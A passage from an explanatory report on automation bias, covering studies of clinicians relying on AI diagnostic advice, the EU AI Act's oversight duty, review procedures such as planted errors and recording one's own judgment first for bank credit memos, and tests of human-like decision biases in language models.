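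Nor did any group see CORA's answers without citations. The experiment therefore can't show whether the citations added anything to the 11.8-point gain.

CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers, so patient data stays in the hospital and the model doesn't change without notice. Stronger models would give physicians fewer wrong answers. CORA scored 93.0% with GPT-5 on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew their sample. It is unknown whether physicians would resist a stronger model's rarer errors more or less often than they resist Scout's.

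The questions also favored the system, because the researchers used only the 45.5% of the full set that CORA classified as having enough evidence. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, CORA with Llama-4 Scout was right only 62.2% of the time, even after the same selection. At that rate, physicians would see much more wrong advice. If they adopted and resisted advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the tool would start to reduce their accuracy when wrong advice to physicians who were right became about 1.8 times as common as right advice to physicians who were wrong. In the experiment, that ratio was only 0.28. But physicians who kept seeing wrong answers would presumably trust the tool less, so the adoption and resistance rates would change.

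Some conditions of the CORA experiment made checking harder than it would be in a clinic. The physicians had agreed not to consult other sources, and the researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which is less than two minutes per question. Checking was easier in other ways, because the physicians saw the cited text with relevant sentences highlighted and had already committed to an answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. A physician who opens the AI answer first may well resist fewer errors than the physicians in the experiment did.

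### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can write wrong advice themselves instead of waiting for a model to make mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

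The large falls in accuracy are differences between readings with right and wrong suggestions, not between aided and unaided readings, so part of each fall comes from losing good advice. Sánchez finds that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies, while large randomised trials show that AI support improves cancer detection in breast screening. The radiologists also saw a suggested category, whereas a language model can write a persuasive argument for its answer.

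Qazi and colleagues ran the closest equivalent with a language model. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

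Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

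Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so differences in their confidence are unlikely to explain the result, though they could in the CORA experiment. But the comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals does suggest this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, reports that wrong AI recommendations made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

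Physicians who agree with a wrong model may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the physician saw its suggestions in 140 of them, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see its suggestions and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not.

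So most of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have occurred anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so visible errors may have misled nobody. The CORA experiment handles this problem better in one respect, because the 17 physicians' answers that changed after wrong advice had all been right beforehand.

Overall, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when they could see the suggestions, up from 65% when they could not. The gain came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, accuracy was about eight points lower with the assistant, perhaps because there was little left to gain and the suggestions could only distract. The benefit may be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the cases were deliberately difficult and the physicians without visible suggestions could not look anything up.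 The company that makes the assistant employs at least one of the authors.

### Experience as protection

Experience seems to help physicians resist wrong advice, but it does not fully protect them. In the mammography study, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced ones. They still did far worse than when it was right, and the study included only five very experienced radiologists.

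*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, compared residents at two levels of training. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level (odds ratio 0.09), but the study included only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much weaker. The CORA experiment adds little evidence on whether experience protects against automation bias. Physicians at every level of experience became more accurate, but only 48 decisions involved wrong advice and a correct first answer, which is too few to divide among several levels.

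Physicians who most need protection from AI errors are often the ones AI helps most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians in a Chinese hospital five rare blood disease cases each. Recently trained physicians and those from other specialties improved significantly after seeing a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1. Blood specialists, who started with much higher scores, did not improve significantly.

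Cusacovich and colleagues similarly found that the physicians with the lowest unaided accuracy gained about 35 points, while those with the highest had no measurable gain. Part of that difference probably isn't real, because the researchers judged ability from the same unaided consultations that served as the baseline. A physician who was unlucky in those consultations would look weak and then seem to improve.

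A hospital would gain the most by giving the tool to junior physicians, but senior physicians would check its errors more reliably. Training juniors to use AI may narrow this gap, but Qazi and colleagues' course did not prevent large losses. All their physicians had taken the course, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

### Explanations as protection

An explanation should help a reviewer more than a bare answer, because she can look for the step that went wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. A control group worked without AI. The other radiologists received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason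 for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group. The single diagnosis gave a gain of 5.0 points and the list 2.5, neither of which was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model support a more modest conclusion.

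| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, they agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time. They may have recognised it from the images and paid little attention to the reasoning.

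The list of five did much worse. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. However, the model was wrong on only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, and on different numbers of cases in the other formats, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

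The model was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases) than with a single diagnosis (75%) or for the top item on the list (65%), so some of the step-by-step group's advantage must come from better advice. That group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. It had no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, although this restriction also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most.

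Yu and colleagues tested explanations differently, by showing physicians ChatGPT-o1's reasoning after they had responded to its list of diagnoses. Scores did not rise significantly further. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians rarely found it, and the reasoning did not help them do so. Yu and colleagues report odds ratios of around 50 for the effect of the omission, but the confidence intervals run from about 6 or 7 to several thousand. Some of this effect is also to be expected, since a list that lacks the right diagnosis can hardly lead anyone to it.

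Pictures can have the same effect as citations. According to Chanda and colleagues, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) found that heatmaps highlighting the part of an X-ray behind an AI diagnosis made radiologists quicker to defer to the diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

Citations and explanations also cover only what the model has written. Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on specialist referrals and found that omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up visit, made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the systems.

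## Review procedures that make people check

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians did much worse with flawed AI advice than with sound advice, although all of them had trained in evaluating such advice. Psychologists have also developed procedures that go beyond training by changing the steps a reviewer has to take. European law on AI starts with the reviewer's knowledge.

### Article 14 and awareness

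The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job applicants. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the supplier to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

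The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards. Companies must, however, already support their staff's "AI literacy". Marlow's loan would be outside Article 14 anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies.

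In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They mainly criticise the Act for placing the duty concerning automation bias on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, when many causes of the bias lie with deployers, the organisations that use them. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank decides how many memos an officer reads in a day and whether she answers for her mistakes. Article 26 tells deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article 26 together with the article that does, and so extend the duty to deployers.

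Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot satisfy Article 14 merely by displaying a notice that people tend to trust AI too much, because the article requires oversight to be effective. A breach would still be hard to prove, since awareness is a state of mind, one wrong approval does not establish a bias, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. An expert could look for signs of inattention in the records, such as an officer who approved a four-page memo in 20 seconds. An experiment on the bank's own review process would be better evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators would require such an expensive test for every system. They propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

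The Act is also one-sided because it mentions excessive trust but not excessive doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may encourage overseers to reject too many of a system's outputs. The physicians in the CORA experiment erred more often by doubting the AI than by trusting it, so a provider that made them more suspicious might comply with Article 14 while lowering their accuracy.

### Highlighting possible errors

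Software can point to particular sentences instead of warning people about errors in general. Renée Gosline of MIT and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture tested this in an experiment they describe in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024) gives the sample as 140 Accenture research professionals. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT text and the prompts that produced it, and could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source.

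The researchers told participants that the highlighting came from a tool Accenture might build. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the output listed material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt and other sources, and so were probably right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all three colours, only orange and blue, or no highlighting.

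| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | | Not significant | 61% |

Highlighting had a smaller effect on errors than on omissions. The group without highlighting missed 31% more errors than the groups with it in the first task and 10% more in the second. The difference may have shrunk because the second text was easier or because people had begun to ignore the colours.

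The result for omissions is more encouraging, because a reviewer who checks a memo sentence by sentence won't find them. But readers still overlooked about half the omissions when the tool listed them on the page. The method would also need some adjustment for a credit memo, because Marlow's file might run to hundreds of pages and a four-page memo has to leave out nearly all of it. The tool would need to distinguish important omissions, such as a departing customer, from trivial ones, such as the auditor's postal address.

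Purple highlighting took more time and had no visible benefit. It gave readers more marks to interpret but didn't point out any more errors. It could also falsely reassure a loan officer, because every figure in Marlow's repayment ratio matches the file even though the ratio is wrong.

The experiment probably overstates the method's benefits. People helped choose what to highlight, so the imaginary tool may have been better than one a bank could buy. A real tool would miss some errors, and readers might then trust the unmarked text too much. Gosline's team planted some unmarked errors, but the article gives no separate detection rate for them. The lack of a significant difference in time also doesn't rule out a modest increase, which the researchers could easily have missed because three equal groups would have had fewer than 50 people each.

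Participants' summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, which suggests that most people edited the draft instead of writing their own. Afterwards, the three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they were more aware of the errors to look for. Gosline's team suspects that overconfidence explains this. Another possibility is that people with highlighting relied on the colours to find errors, so they learned little they could use on an unmarked text. Highlighting helped people catch more errors without making them feel more aware, which is a problem when a law requires awareness.

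### Recording one's own judgment first

Highlighting still leaves the reader anchored on the model's text. The wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests making an estimate before seeing anyone else's number. At the bank, the officer would open the audited accounts, work out Marlow's repayment ratio and write down the two or three largest risks. The software would save her answers and only then show her the memo. Wherever the two differed, she would write a sentence saying which was right and why. This could expose the faulty ratio, the $1.4 million cash figure and the missing customer.

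In *Who Goes First* (2022), veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI system's findings more often when they saw them alongside the X-ray than when they had to make a provisional decision first. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but anchoring on its findings improved their performance only slightly because they also followed its mistakes.

A randomised trial with a language model gives less support to deciding before seeing the system's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. One group saw the analysis of a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system and then revised them. In both groups, the system could also compare the physician's analysis with its own.

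Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising their answers. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the order may have made no difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Both groups scored higher than physicians without AI, who scored 75%.

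These results don't show that deciding first is useless as a control. The model averaged 87% on its own, so a physician who just followed it would have done well. Making people less dependent on the model can't help much when it is usually right and they are right less often. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, which would better test whether deciding first helps people catch errors. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and it was too small to detect a difference much below ten points.

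*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) is similarly inconclusive about when physicians should consult an AI system. Physicians became substantially more accurate whether they consulted it after making a diagnosis or while working on one. But junior specialists used it afterwards and residents used it throughout, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of experience.

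Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's first answer can influence the model. In a random sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. The model sometimes followed her answers even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A reviewer may then mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation when the model has partly copied the physician.

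The loan officer should therefore record her judgment where the model cannot read it before finishing its draft. The instructions for the system in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) include a weaker safeguard, which gives the clinician the option of sharing her reasoning before the model starts. If she declines, the model analyses the case on its own and then prompts her to add her reasoning.

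Even if deciding before seeing the model's answer does not improve accuracy, it produces a useful record. If an officer signs a memo with a wrong ratio, the bank can see whether she made the same mistake herself or replaced her own correct answer with the model's. In the first case she needs help with credit analysis, and in the second she is deferring to the model.

### Cognitive forcing

Having people record their own answer before they see the AI's is one kind of cognitive forcing, which is any step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were common. They asked 199 people online to choose a substitute for a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal, and a simulated AI offered suggestions. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some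 had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. These steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

Physicians had earlier used the same term for a mental habit, such as reminding themselves to look for a second fracture after finding one. In *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning* (2014), Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognise situations where bias is likely and to apply a corrective strategy. These students made no fewer errors of the targeted kinds than students without the training.

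The most likely explanation for the difference is that Sherbino's students had to remember to use the strategy at the right moment, while Buçinca's participants could not skip the step. This is not certain, because diagnosis is much harder than replacing an ingredient, and the medical students had no AI advice to resist.

For the credit memo, the bank should choose a step that an officer can't complete without doing the check. She can tick a box labelled "I have verified the figures" without opening the accounts, but she has to open them to enter the repayment ratio and the page number of the audited cash figure. The software can hide the memo's recommendation until she fills in both fields. A compulsory wait is easier to build, but she may spend it on something other than the check.

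### Scoring the parts before the whole

A good first page can make a reader less critical of the next three. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend breaking a complex judgment into parts and delaying the overall verdict until every part has a score.

A bank could divide the Marlow review into repayment ability, customers, collateral, management and market. For each part, the officer would read the relevant pages of the file and give a score from 1 to 5, using written examples of what each score means. She would score the parts one at a time, without looking at the memo's recommendation. Two officers could score the same parts separately, so that neither influences the other. The officer would discuss the loan as a whole only after all the scoring was done.

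The best evidence comes from hiring. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes redesigning the Israeli army's interviews with recruits in the 1950s. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving to the next. The total score predicted recruits' later performance much better than interviewers' general impressions had under the old system. An overall impression formed after the scoring did equally well, so intuition was useful once the interviewers had collected the facts.

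Larger reviews have found similar results. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated an average correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. It is not known whether the method works as well on AI memos. It would probably help most with claims that officers often disagree about, such as "management is experienced".

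Scoring each part separately can hide contradictions between parts. An officer who looks at one part at a time could accept both a forecast of slow growth in the market section and an assumption in the repayment section that sales will double. The form can also omit something important. If it has no line for customers, the officer may miss the departing customer, however carefully they score everything else.

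### Why people miss rare errors

As a model improves, its reviewers get less practice at finding errors and are likely to miss a larger share of them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

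Some of this is a reasonable response to experience. Suppose each memo gives the officer a feeling of suspicion, x. Among sound memos, x is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and among faulty memos it is distributed in the same way around d. A larger d means that she is better at telling them apart. She queries a memo when x is above a threshold k. If a missed error and a needless query count equally, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

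k = d/2 + (1/d) · ln((1 − p)/p),

where p is the share of memos that contain an error. The table uses d = 3, which matches the experiment's result at 50%.

| Share with an error | Best threshold k | Errors missed, by the formula | Tools missed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 16% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 30% |

The officer is equally skilled in all three rows. In the bottom row she misses half the errors because nearly all her suspicions turn out to be groundless, so she requires stronger evidence before raising one. Telling her to concentrate doesn't address this.

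A missed error in a loan is usually far worse than a needless query. If it is r times as bad, the best threshold k falls by ln(r)/d. With r = 99 and errors in 1% of memos, k returns to 1.5. In 10,000 memos, the officer would then catch about 93 of the 100 errors and raise about 660 needless queries. If her manager complains about those queries, she will probably raise her threshold again.

People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and their attention fades during long, uneventful tasks. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University, says of bank staff that if nothing is ever wrong, the reviewer's brain "will tune out". The article also reports a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety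 framework. 34% chose automation bias, more than chose any other factor.

### Planted errors

Another remedy that follows from the formula is to make errors less rare by planting test errors. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a real bag, then identifies it as a test whether or not the screener spots it. Screeners therefore see threats regularly even though real bombs are extremely rare, and supervisors can measure how many of the fake ones each screener finds.

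In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback reduced the number of rare targets that people missed afterwards. The effect may differ for credit memos, which take much longer to check than pictures.

A bank could plant an error in one memo out of 20. An officer who reads ten memos a day would then see a planted error about every two days, however rare real errors were. The bank should plant the kinds of error its model actually makes, such as leaving out an important warning. The software must show her any planted error as soon as she finishes her review, and restore the correct memo before anyone uses it, so that the control doesn't itself cause a bad loan.

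The bank can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones it has missed. Suppose officers find 60% of the planted errors and 30 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50, so officers missed about 20. The estimate is rough when few errors are planted. If officers find 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 36% to 81%. The estimate is also too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, for example because whoever wrote them used a clumsier style than the model.

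The consultant Leigh Coney, also cited in American Banker, recommends planting errors and sharing anonymized results with the team. He also suggests that reviewers record their confidence before and after checking, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. These are a practitioner's proposals, not experimental findings. A bank can test them cheaply by planting errors for two groups of officers and telling only one group how it did.

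### Training and changes to the task

*Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach* (Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experimental articles on reducing bias by changing something outside the decision-maker's head, such as a form, the order of tasks or the make-up of a group. The articles reported that 80 of the 100 strategies tested worked, six worked partly and 14 did not work. Of the 100, 59 changed how people received information, for example by highlighting parts of it, 34 changed the procedure and seven changed the group.

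The 80% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The review counted a strategy as effective if it produced any statistically significant difference, however small. Journals are also more likely to publish successes than failures. Only 13 studies recruited people from the relevant line of work, while 28 used only students.

Dharanikota and colleagues argue against relying on training because training requires people to notice when they are at risk of bias, often under pressure, and people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Their argument is sensible, and Sherbino's result fits it. But their review excluded studies of training and incentives, so it can't show that changing the task works better.

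Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015) that a single session with a training game reduced several biases by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% at least two months later. They measured the effect with tests of bias rather than decisions on the job, and the training did not cover automation bias.

A bank needs both training and forms, because a form can make a loan officer calculate a ratio but can't teach her to include the new loan's payments. Once she knows how, a blank field she has to fill in will probably help more than another general warning about AI errors. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline similarly warns against "individual-level solutions for structural problems".

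### The cost of friction

One objection to these procedures is that they use up the time the model was supposed to save. Hall gives the example of an AI system that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. In the Accenture experiment, the full set of colours increased the time taken by 43% to 61%. The physicians in Everett's study took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, although the difference was not statistically significant.

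Whether a check is worth its time depends on the loan. Suppose it takes an officer 20 minutes, at a cost of $30, and raises the share of errors she catches from 30% to 60%. If 2% of memos contain an error, the check prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 missed errors per memo. It pays for itself if a missed error costs the bank more than $30 / 0.006 = $5,000 on average. If a better model makes errors in only 0.2% of memos, this threshold rises to $50,000. The bank might keep the check for loans of Marlow's size and drop it for small ones. Accenture similarly asks the owner of each AI project four questions and adds steps if the answers suggest a high risk.

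People may also dislike being slowed down. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the veterinary radiologists found the AI less useful when they had to decide first. Staff who resent a step will look for ways around it, such as copying last week's ratio into the blank field. A manager who chooses the review software staff like most may well pick the version that catches the fewest errors.

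But friction does not always cause resentment. Highlighting had no significant effect on participants' trust in language models or their willingness to use them. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline describes looking for a "Goldilocks zone" with neither too much friction nor too little. The bank could find the right amount by planting errors and removing any step that doesn't increase the share of them that officers catch. Officers may accept the remaining steps more readily if they can see which errors those steps have helped them catch.

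## Human-like decision biases in language models

A loan officer who works out Marlow's repayment ratio before opening the memo protects herself from being anchored by the model's first number, but her calculation doesn't prevent the same bias in the model. If an irrelevant figure on the file's cover sheet pulls the recommended loan upwards, the memo will be biased however carefully she reads it. Researchers look for such effects by giving language models the experiments that psychologists designed for people.

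### A test on student admissions

One of the larger early tests is BiasBuster, a set of 13,465 prompts about college admissions. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote new prompts about invented students so that the prompts could not have been in the models' training data. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

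The tests cover bias from three sources. Prompt-induced bias comes from the user's wording. For example, the researchers asked a model whether it would admit a student, then whether it would reject the same student. Sequential bias comes from the model's own earlier answers. To test for it, the researchers showed the model one student after another, left its decisions in the conversation, and then repeated the test with the students in a different order. Inherent bias comes from training and needs no trigger in the prompt. For this test, the model chose one of four students, and each student appeared in every position. The models tended to favour the first two positions.

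The wording of the question had a large effect on GPT-4's admissions decisions. The table shows the share of students it admitted under each wording, with and without three remedies.

| Remedy | Asked whether to admit | Asked whether to reject | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 78.0% | 40.5 |
| A warning about cognitive bias | 36.0% | 83.0% | 47.0 |
| One good and one bad example | 37.0% | 94.0% | 57.0 |
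| The model rewrites the question first | 27.0% | 28.0% | 1.0 |

When GPT-4 gave a yes-or-no answer, the answer was mostly "no" for both questions. A simple tendency to answer "no" could therefore explain much of the gap. This differs from the human framing effect, in which people weigh gains and losses differently.

Echterhoff and colleagues call the last remedy "selfhelp". The model is told to rewrite the prompt so that a reviewer would not be biased, and then answers its own version. This works when the biasing words are in the prompt. It works less well on sequential bias, which comes from earlier decisions rather than from words the model can delete. For that bias, the researchers instead let each model revise its decisions with all the students in view. The two Llama models changed 40% and 52% of their decisions, which looks more like confusion than a correction of bias.

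BiasBuster measures how consistent a model's decisions are, because the students are invented and nobody knows which of them deserved a place. The smaller Llama model admitted 0.2% of students when asked one question and none when asked the other, so its decisions were almost perfectly consistent but useless for admissions.

### One loan file and two irrelevant numbers

A bank can run a similar test on Marlow's file. Suppose the model must recommend the maximum loan. The tester adds a line to the cover sheet saying that the previous applicant in the queue, a dental practice, asked for $1 million in one version and $5 million in the other. The tester runs each version 20 times, each in a new session. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) used the same design to test whether a low or high number changed the launch price that five models chose for a smartwatch.

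Suppose the average recommended limit is $0.7 million in the first version and $1.1 million in the second. The anchoring index, which comes from work by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, divides the shift in the answers by the distance between the two anchors:

(1.1 − 0.7) / (5 − 1) = 0.10

An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and 1 means that the answers moved as far as the number did. The wheel-of-fortune experiment gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Psychologists normally use medians, and the loan example assumes that the mean and the median are the same. Even an index of 0.10 means that a dentist has changed Marlow's limit by $400,000.

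The index depends on the choice of anchors. If the dentist had asked for $50 million and the limit had risen to $1.2 million, the shift would be larger but the index would be only 0.01. A bank that compares two models should therefore give both the same anchors. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) sets the anchors at about the 15th and 85th percentiles, following Jacowitz and Kahneman.

The tester also has to rule out noise. If the limits in each version have a standard deviation of $0.3 million, the 95% confidence intervals are about $0.2 million to $0.6 million for the shift and 0.05 to 0.15 for the index. More runs would narrow these intervals only for Marlow, so the bank needs to test more files to learn how the model treats loan files in general.

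Both average limits are also wrong. The bank requires a ratio of 1.25, so $900,000 of cash supports payments of $720,000 a year. Payments on existing loans take $600,000 of that, and the remaining $120,000 would cover payments on a new loan of $600,000, before accounting for the departing customer. An anchoring test would not reveal this error, because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

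In an order test, the tester puts the audited accounts first in one version of a loan file and the application form first in the other. In a framing test, she asks whether the bank should approve the loan, then whether it should decline it. In both tests, she counts how often the decision changes. Some changes will be noise. A model that approves a loan 80% of the time, whatever the order, will give different decisions in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. *CogBias* (2026) reports that 30% to 66% of choices in one family of tests depended on order. A bank that gets such a figure should first check how often its model's decisions differ on identical files.

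### What newer models do

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. But those tests and their answers are widely available online, so a model may have learned the answers without losing the bias. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) used alternative questions and anchors in *Anchors in the Machine*. Most of the effects across six open models were still in the direction of the anchor, although their size varied a lot.

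In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 management scenarios. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a biasing detail, and each model answered each version ten times. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between versions, divided by the length of the answer scale. It is positive when the shift is in the same direction as in people.

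| Bias | Average score | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Human |
| Framing | −0.34 | Opposite |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | Opposite, but not statistically reliable |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | Opposite, but not statistically reliable |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | Opposite, but not statistically reliable |
| Availability | −0.04 | No clear effect |

The anchoring score corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. The framing result is more surprising because these models shifted in the opposite direction from humans, and by a larger amount. A bank that checked only for the human bias would find no problem, even though the wording still changed the models' answers. The exact scores deserve little trust because there were only five scenarios per bias.

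Kraishan also found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the models' biases, although it should if those biases came from something like hasty human judgment. Claude's bias was about the same with no reasoning as with several hundred tokens of it, and the other models showed no reliable decline. Telling a model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant.

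*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) probably has the most relevant test for a bank, because a tool that writes credit memos has to search a long file. Models had to answer a question by searching small invented worlds of 19 to 29 short documents. In the anchoring test, the first page of results listed one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one neutral document, and the researchers swapped the positions of the first two. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The figures are in percentage points.

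| Model | Extra wrong answers when the wrong document came first | The same, with all the evidence supplied at once | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21.5 |

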